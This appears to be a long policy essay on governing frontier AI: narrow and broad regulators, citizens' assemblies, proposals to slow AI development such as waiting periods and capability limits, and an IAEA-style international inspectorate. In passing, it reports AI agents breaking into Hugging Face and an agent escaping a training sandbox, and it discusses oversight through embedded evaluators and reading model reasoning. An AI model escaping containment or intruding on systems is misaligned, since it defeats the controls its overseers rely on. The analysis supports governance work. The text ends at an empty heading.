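Supporters of a frontier regulator can reply that a narrow body is easier to get through a legislature, staff and run well, and that other agencies could still deal with discrimination. These two claims should be tested separately.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by the end of November, even though a narrow bill should be easier to pass because it has fewer opponents. In January, however, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill, which then went to the House, would let victims of AI-generated sexual images sue. A proposal about one familiar harm can evidently attract broad support, although this one would not create an agency or require much public money.

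The argument about staffing is better, since a frontier body would oversee only about five companies. The AI Now Institute points out that Walmart would count as an AI company if a broader regulator covered every company that develops AI for internal use. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, about 720 times CAISI's reported budget. But a small body can also struggle to keep good people. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that Chris Fall left as CAISI's director after three months.

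A narrow body would also be easier to defend in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the long-standing rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The court also expects Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic importance. Congress could define a frontier regulator's powers fairly precisely, but a law requiring an agency to prevent AI harms in general would invite years of litigation.

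The narrow body would have less work than the broad regulator, but it would still be hard to run well because the science it relies on is less settled. An agency can compare how often a hiring program selects men and women, but there is no agreed test for loss of control.

The hardest disagreement is over which harms matter most. Suppose biased software wrongly deprives 100,000 people of a job each year, while frontier AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million. The software affects far more people in a typical year, but the disaster's expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 10. Nobody can measure this probability well. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, distinguishes real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and wants evaluators to use established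 risk-assessment methods. Those methods justify demanding better evidence from people who predict catastrophe, but the lack of a reliable estimate does not mean the risk is small.

The groups are right that a frontier regulator would leave most people affected by AI unprotected. But it could coexist with regulators that enforce other laws, so this is mainly an argument for enforcing those laws too. The groups' objection becomes much stronger if a narrow federal law displaces broader state laws. Public Citizen's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech* attacked the White House's recommendations for this reason.

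### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In five national polls in 2026, 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The questions differed, and none of them measured how much slower people want AI to move or what they would give up for it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making such choices in private, without political accountability.

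The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants to put the choice to a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. National assemblies often have 100 to 150 members and meet over several weekends. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the members resemble the population in age, sex and region. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed that a global assembly agree on limits for AI and a bill of rights, and that local assemblies write specific policies. They cited Ireland, where assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to successful referendums.

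A worldwide draw would change who has influence. An assembly of 150 people that matched the world's population would have about 53 members from China and India combined and six from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. People outside the United States might trust this assembly more than a US regulator, but the US government would have little reason to obey the assembly.

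In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, explain how an assembly might help to slow a race. They compare the labs to hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare if the others seem likely to leave. The two-company race takes this form when going fast alone earns 2, less than the 3 each company earns if both are cautious. Being cautious alone earns nothing, and if both go fast, each earns 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival is cautious, caution earns 3*p* on average and going fast earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Caution is better when *p* is above one half, so a trustworthy report that the rival is keeping its promise could be enough to make caution the better choice.

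Landemore and Tang think this assurance needs inspection and a witness every side trusts. Evaluators hired by the labs to judge them against their own thresholds cannot reassure a competitor or a rival government. An assembly independent of both labs and governments might be more credible, but its members could not inspect a model themselves and would still need independent evaluators. The argument also fails if a company would rather win the race than slow down along with its competitors.

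The independence is hard to reconcile with Landemore's faster plan. A full global process would take years, so Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests three tiers:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
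3. Local and national assemblies, preferably with referendums, feed into a global assembly that the United Nations would convene. It could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

The first tier would depend on the companies whose power the process is meant to limit. Landemore admits that chatbot users are not representative and that AI models tend to narrow the world's range of moral views, and relies on the later tiers to correct both problems. Two company exercises provide some evidence that the method is practical. Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week, and Meta organised small-group discussions among almost 6,500 people in 32 countries. Neither exercise gave participants power over a company's decisions.

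The resulting constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though courts cannot enforce it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. But the governments and companies that control the chips would have to impose this penalty, and the assembly is supposed to restrain some of them. Democracy Without Borders describes an earlier idea from Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas that would have given citizens more direct power by having a worldwide assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board.

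*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) gives a sensible answer to the objections about expertise and speed. An assembly should not try to diagnose a technical incident, because that requires specialists, quick decisions and sometimes dangerous information. It is better suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether officials respected them. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes' notice to withdraw Fable 5, which is too little time for an assembly to deliberate, but an assembly could have decided beforehand what evidence would justify such an order and reviewed the order a month later.

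Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to random selection and temporary deliberation, and more to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Once its members go home, a temporary assembly cannot negotiate, strike or sue if a company ignores it, as a union can. Assemblies and lasting organisations such as unions may work best together. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies to become a regular part of international AI governance. In Canada, civil-society groups organised their own consultation after the government gave the public only 30 days to comment on its AI strategy, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026).

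### The four test systems under a harm-based regulator

The regulator tested here combines the main demands of consumer, labour and civil-rights groups, though no group has proposed exactly this design. It could require companies to prove that an AI system is safe and beneficial before selling it for use in important decisions, demand documentation of general-purpose models, ban some uses and impose large fines. People harmed by AI could sue, and workers and affected communities would have seats on the regulator's governing body.

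The hiring tool, which every company plan leaves out, would be one of the regulator's first cases. The developer would have to show that the tool finds better workers than the employer's current method and does not discriminate. If it failed, no employer could buy it. If it passed and later began to reject too many women, the regulator could withdraw approval, and applicants could claim damages. Worker representatives might ask for a human to review each rejection, or for a ban on judging candidates by their facial expressions. The developer would not be exempt for being small, though the cost of the trials might put it out of business.

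The regulator would be less prepared for the cyber model. The documentation might reveal the model's hacking skill, but the rules on important decisions might not apply to a model sold for general use. The hospital that a criminal attacked could sue if it could prove that the attack would have failed without the model. To stop the release, the regulator would need a specialist team and a specific power to block models with dangerous abilities, as a frontier body would.

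If the duty to prove safety began with a sale, a company might never have to prove that a model it used only in-house was safe. Drug law offers a partial solution by requiring manufacturers to get permission before testing a new drug on people, years before they can sell it. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to get permission before giving an unreleased model wide access to the company's computers. Employees on the governing body might also learn of the model before outsiders, but they could be reluctant to report a project that their jobs depended on.

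A regulator could control the foreign open-weight model more easily in businesses than on private computers. The FDA can have suspect products stopped at the border, but a downloaded file does not pass through customs. A bank that used the model to decide on loans would still have to prove that its lending system was safe and fair, wherever the model came from. The approval requirement would not reach a criminal who used the same model to attack the bank, because the criminal would not apply.

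## Should an institution be able to slow AI development?

A rule about releases is fairly easy to check, because everyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale. To slow development, an institution would have to control what happens earlier, when a company trains a model or uses one to build its successor. Outsiders can see very little of this. A data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and nothing about the building changes when a company puts a finished model to work on research. Somebody would have to read the company's computing records and talk to its staff to find out which model is doing which job.

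People in the field call deliberate control of the speed of AI development "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three ways to do it. An input limit caps the resources, such as computing power, that a company uses to improve AI. A safety gate stops development at a certain point until the company meets a safety standard. A speed limit caps progress over a given period. Input limits are the easiest to measure, but Leicht thinks they would be fairly easy to game. If a rule limited research to 30 percent of a company's chips, for example, the company might run experiments on its customers and count the experiments as customer service. Leicht would use all three methods in sequence.

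Leicht also separates pacing from safety law. Someone could oppose detailed safety rules and still want AI progress to slow so that defenders have time to fix the software flaws each new model can find.

### The employees' request for tools

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,386 people have signed. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that society may need the option to gain time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

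The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. So many senior people rarely ask for the means to restrain their own work, but they probably disagree about when to use them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

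### Amodei's waiting period

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down now. He reached this view because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

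He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, as government supervisors do in some large banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The other two steps depend on this access because, without it, a company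 that promised to stop training could continue in secret. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic's June framework had not clearly covered models that only employees use. Parekh (2026) points out in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the government's new powers come close to requiring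 a licence to train models.

The most original provision is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. The advantage of a waiting period is that it starts automatically. To block a training run, an agency has to show that the risk is unacceptable, which is hard without agreed tests. To apply a waiting period, it only has to be shown that the new model is significantly more capable than the old one.

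Amodei would also set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security. In September he had considered limiting the computing power used for research instead. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers the limit on computing power and expects decisions about thresholds to be contested, given the state of risk assessment. Lifland has the stronger argument for now, because inspectors could count chips even while experts disagreed about what makes a model safe. Inspectors would still have to catch companies that mislabel research.

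### Altman and Brockman's limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI labs agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen quote their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

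To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

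Different companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, noted that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 76 on a computer program, one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.76, while one that splits it into 120 scores 0.63 and appears much closer to the limit. Each lab also tests its models on its own private code. An outside tester could solve both problems by scoring every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters.

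A better test would still miss much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures showing that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on perplexity would apply equally to both models. Kaplan also warned that labs subject to such a limit would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki has proposed combining perplexity with other measurements but has not yet specified them.

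Pachocki is clearer about what should end a slowdown. Labs would stay below the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to labs that broke it. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the memo a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but a lab could endorse the memo today without changing anything. OpenAI showed that it can stop voluntarily when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from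 a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

### Immediate limits and a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, wants limits now rather than after a threshold is reached. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), urged countries in September to press companies to limit the practice until research has made it safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already made the same demand. Brakel also wants binding independent oversight, and investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. But "limit" could mean anything from a small reduction to an almost complete stop, and Brakel does not say who would decide that the research was finished.

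Brakel insists that governments must not offer AI companies protection from lawsuits in return for accepting inspectors. Amodei agrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as writing that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

The strongest and oldest demand comes from the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

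The prohibition reverses the burden of proof. Amodei's waiting period lets a company proceed after 90 days unless an agency finds a reason to stop it, whereas the prohibition lets nobody proceed while scientists disagree, which could be for decades. The prohibition is also the only one of the five proposals that requires public consent. A referendum or citizens' assemblies could measure consent, but the signatories did not choose a method or explain how a regulator would recognise superintelligence before a company had built it. In practice, a law would have to ban something easier to observe, such as training runs above a certain size.

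| | What starts a slowdown | Who decides | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Not specified | Not specified | Methods still to be developed | Not specified |
| Amodei's essays | A much more capable model starts the wait; an unacceptable risk or a missed safety standard allows a block | Legislators set the wait; an agency can extend it or block training | Embedded evaluators, officials and licensed testers | 60 to 90 days for the wait; better safety and security for a block |
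| Altman and Brockman's memo | A model reaches an agreed limit | The labs, by agreement, with society deciding how far AI should exceed people | Nobody named | Adequate safeguards |
| Future of Life Institute | Starts immediately | Governments, by pressing companies | Independent overseers, later helped by hardware | Research that makes self-improvement safe |
| Superintelligence Statement | Starts immediately | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |

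### How much time can one company buy?

Anthropic has applied some of Amodei's ideas to itself. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it.

The AI Futures Project put both measures into its model of AI progress. In the model, the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The delay had little effect because Anthropic postponed one stage of the work and continued the rest. Its researchers can keep inventing better methods until January, then use them in the postponed training run.

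The 14-day wait would slow development more, because it would apply again to each new model. If companies observed it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes, for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

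*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but his own waiting period would provide perhaps a third of one year.

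A company could stop all its research, but its competitors would limit how much this slowed AI development. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead and stops for six. Its nearest rival catches up after two months, so the pause delays progress by two months, and for the other four the company only falls behind. This is the cautious company's position in the two-company race, where it earns nothing if its rival goes fast. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One company acting alone can therefore delay progress by a few months at most, and Anthropic's six-week delay achieved much less.

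The delay could still be useful. Anthropic is using the time to protect its models against theft and has been moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, which might make the next model safer even if it arrives only slightly later. A company that delays voluntarily can also learn what a legally required delay would cost. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a large loss. In September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, but that could achieve little unless other companies slowed down too.

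### Would China overtake the United States?

The same arithmetic applies between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as admitting that the lead of American companies, chiefly over China, limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow down by more than this lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even by giving up its whole lead, the United States could therefore delay development by a year at best.

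Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that a slowdown in America would also slow China. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and can steal American models and methods. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This is a good point about companies that depend on copying, but it weakens as Chinese research becomes more original. Mowshowitz adds that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as by tightening controls on chip exports.

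The strength of the objection depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks researchers need many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A domestic law might be enough on Amodei's view, but on Lifland's it is mainly a first step towards an international agreement.

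### What would people lose by waiting?

Slowing AI development can also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A four-month delay would then lead to about 330,000 deaths. If the delay reduced the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people by one in a thousand, it would save a million lives on average, more than the number lost. With a reduction of only one in 100,000, it would save 10,000, far fewer than the number lost. People who disagree about slowing down often disagree mainly about how much it would reduce the chance of disaster.

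The waiting period restricts only the use of a model to improve its successors, so doctors and scientists could use the new model in the meantime if it was safe enough to release, whereas a prohibition would deny them any benefits that only superintelligence could bring. Leicht argues that people who want fast progress might even prefer pacing, because a government alarmed by a sudden jump in capability could take much harsher measures, such as shutting down a lab.

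### Who would control the brakes?

Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead. This criticism applies most strongly to Altman and Brockman's plan, since the labs themselves would agree on the limits.

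A government with power over training could abuse it too. It might stop one company and approve another that had supported the president, or keep the most capable models for its own use. Amodei would require a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, but would still give the government this power, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. A fixed waiting period is less open to abuse than a power to block, because officials have less to decide. But if an agency can extend the wait without limit, there is little difference between the two.

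### Can anyone define the threshold?

Amodei's waiting period covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", which a law would have to define numerically. A company could avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps. If the rule applied to any model at least 10 percent better than the previous one, five improvements of 3 percent each would add up to almost 16 percent without triggering a wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed a waiting period. It would also need a measure of capability that reflects reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

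A crude rule may be better than none. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI soon, and thinks that without a workable method ready, officials will ban new models or order companies to stop automating research. Embedded evaluators could help with cases that a formula misses, but Leicht doubts that even they could keep track if AI systems were quickly building their own successors.

### The in-house model under the five proposals

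These proposals were written for the case of the in-house model, which its developer uses only to automate AI research. The employees' statement would not affect that model yet, because the tools the employees ask for do not exist.

Under Amodei's law, the developer would have to assess the risks before training the model and again before using it. After training, it could not use the model for capabilities research for at least 60 days, or 90 days under a longer rule. Its researchers could continue using the previous model during that time. Embedded evaluators would need access to the company's computing records to confirm that the new model was doing only permitted work, such as finding security flaws. Confirming this could be difficult, because a tool that makes training more reliable may make the next model both safer and more capable. If the evaluators found a serious danger, the government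 could forbid the company to use the model at all.

Altman and Brockman's limit would apply if a model's perplexity crossed an agreed threshold, but the developer would do the measuring. The developer might also have improved the model mostly through reinforcement learning, which would hardly have changed its perplexity.

The Future of Life Institute's demand would restrict the model from its first day. The Superintelligence Statement might not, because a model can automate research without surpassing people at everything. In that case, the developer would violate the Statement's prohibition only by using the model to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would have to know the purpose of the research.

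## What could an international AI institution do?

A slowdown in the United States alone could last only about as long as American companies' lead. A longer one would need an agreement that also covered Chinese developers, and somebody would have to check that countries kept to it. International bodies could also do less ambitious work, such as assessing evidence or agreeing on tests, and governments have made the most progress on those tasks.

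### Four possible jobs

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four model institutions. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos counted seven in a literature review the same year. Most of these would do one or more of four jobs: scientific assessment, standards, verification, and shared access to AI or joint development of it. The idea of a single organisation that does several of these jobs is older. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an intergovernmental body that would begin as a forum for debate and acquire regulatory powers as support for it grew.

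Three of the eleven people who wrote the Ho paper worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another, Gillian Hadfield, was an OpenAI contractor. The group was nevertheless frank about the weaknesses of its designs.

Scientific assessment requires the least from governments. The usual model is the UN's climate panel, whose latest assessment drew on 14,000 papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 countries. In 2023 there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and Ho and colleagues worried that governments would politicise a panel's conclusions. The UN now has such a panel for AI. In September 2026 it warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The warning came about two months after the break-in, whereas a full climate assessment takes years.

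Shared standards would spare small countries the work of designing their own tests and would let a developer satisfy many governments at once. But international negotiations are slow, and a model at the frontier when talks begin may be outdated and freely available by the time they end.

Ho and colleagues proposed that the same organisation set standards and verify compliance, but a government can adopt a standard without letting anyone in to check. The mildest form of verification is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. In aviation, an international organisation audits each country's regulator. Nuclear inspectors go further and visit the sites themselves. It is harder to get governments to agree to more intrusive checks.

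Shared access to advanced AI could help countries that private developers serve badly. Ho and colleagues compared this to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries. An institution could also offer access as a reward for accepting rules. But AI models are easier to misuse than vaccines, because a model that helps a country repair its software can help somebody else attack it. A joint safety laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, would need access to the companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

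### How nuclear inspections work

Plans for verification usually start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and each signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. The country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors then measure samples, check seals and cameras, and compare the accounts with what they find:

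material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of uranium-235, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and has 219 kg left. One kilogram is missing, which could be a measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so inspectors don't have to account for every gram.

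Inspectors can use the method to detect that material is missing from a declared plant, but not to find a secret one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places.

The 35-country board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report violations of nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council, which can then impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran in February 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. In return for accepting safeguards, countries get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as power and medicine.

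The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Those countries choose which of their sites to open to inspectors, and each can veto UN sanctions. The IAEA therefore mostly polices countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect countries such as Finland and Kenya but rarely inspect the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers and a veto each. The arms-control treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles are a better precedent, because they restrained the two leading nuclear powers.

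### What could inspectors count?

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Few countries take part in making the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs a great many. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each could perform 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40 percent of that in practice. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, partly because it uses so much electricity.

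However, the number of chips needed keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability drops about tenfold every two years. If that drop came entirely from better methods, the same model would need 2,900 chips after two years and 290 after four, few enough to hide in a warehouse.

Accounting can detect stolen uranium because the stock shrinks, but it doesn't work for a model's trained parameters. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the inspectors' equation would show nothing missing. A trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

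Research is even harder to monitor, because a better training method may take only a page of mathematics to describe. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Countries never agreed on a way to verify compliance with it, and the same laboratories and microbes can be used for medicine or weapons.

Governments may also fear that inspectors will pass secrets to their own countries. Ho and colleagues suggested that automated monitoring could examine large training runs without revealing those secrets. If that worked, an agency modeled on the IAEA could probably police very large training runs for some years. That would be useful, but it would not control copied models or the methods for making smaller ones.

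### From an inspectorate to a forum

Sam Altman has invoked the nuclear agency for more than three years, but the institution he proposes has changed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. It would leave smaller projects alone, and individual countries would decide what an AI may say. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year.

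A year later Altman emphasised rivalry. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a US-led coalition to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, with tighter security, many more data centres and a policy on export controls. In 2026 he returned to the earlier theme. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quoted him as saying that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to events. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary.

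His most specific recent proposal appeared in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others. It would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman thinks it could also act as a check on the labs and discourage unsafe racing. SiliconANGLE called enforcement "the open question", since outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. The forum's clearest power is to withhold the technology from those who don't participate, whereas the 2023 authority could have restricted a model's deployment.

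How well that works depends on the alternatives. Suppose access to the best American models would add $10 billion a year to a country's economy, a free Chinese model would add $8 billion, and following the forum's rules would cost $3 billion. The country would stay out, because joining would cost $3 billion and bring in only $2 billion more than the free model. If the free model added only $4 billion, joining would bring in $6 billion more, and the country would join. The offer is most persuasive when American models are far ahead, and it means little to China, which builds its own.

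Countries that joined would also have to trust the US government. In June it temporarily cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most powerful models. Days later Altman told G7 leaders that he recognised their sovereignty but that OpenAI would be governed by US law, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). A forum could promise its members lasting access only if the United States bound itself not to cut foreigners off again. The forum would also have a commercial conflict of interest, because it would reward good behaviour with access to the products that OpenAI and its competitors sell.

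### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. They come from universities, research organisations and industry, including Microsoft, and three of them also worked on the Ho paper. Their system would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
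2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the government's rules and enforcement are good enough, and certifies the country if they are.
4. Other states ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling them chips.

The organisation would not need inspectors in every data centre, and no government would have to let foreigners license its companies. Aviation works similarly, since countries can refuse flights from places whose regulators fail an international audit. So a government that wants its airline to fly to London or New York has a reason to run a competent regulator.

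The plan's trade restrictions would put more pressure on a country than Altman's offer of access, even if the country had its own models. If it exported $100 billion of goods a year to certified states, and a fifth of those goods depended on its uncertified AI, it could lose $20 billion a year. But those goods would be hard to identify. An aircraft has its registration painted on the outside, but a customs officer can't tell which AI model helped to design a washing machine. Companies now use AI so widely that a strict ban might stop most trade with a large economy. A ban on AI services alone would be easier to enforce but much weaker.

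States could impose such a ban without a new organisation. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A small country that did this alone would mostly deprive itself of good software, whereas common certification would close many markets at once. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, which leaves a large gap, since a government could move a dangerous project into a military laboratory and keep its certificate.

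### A ban led by the United States and China

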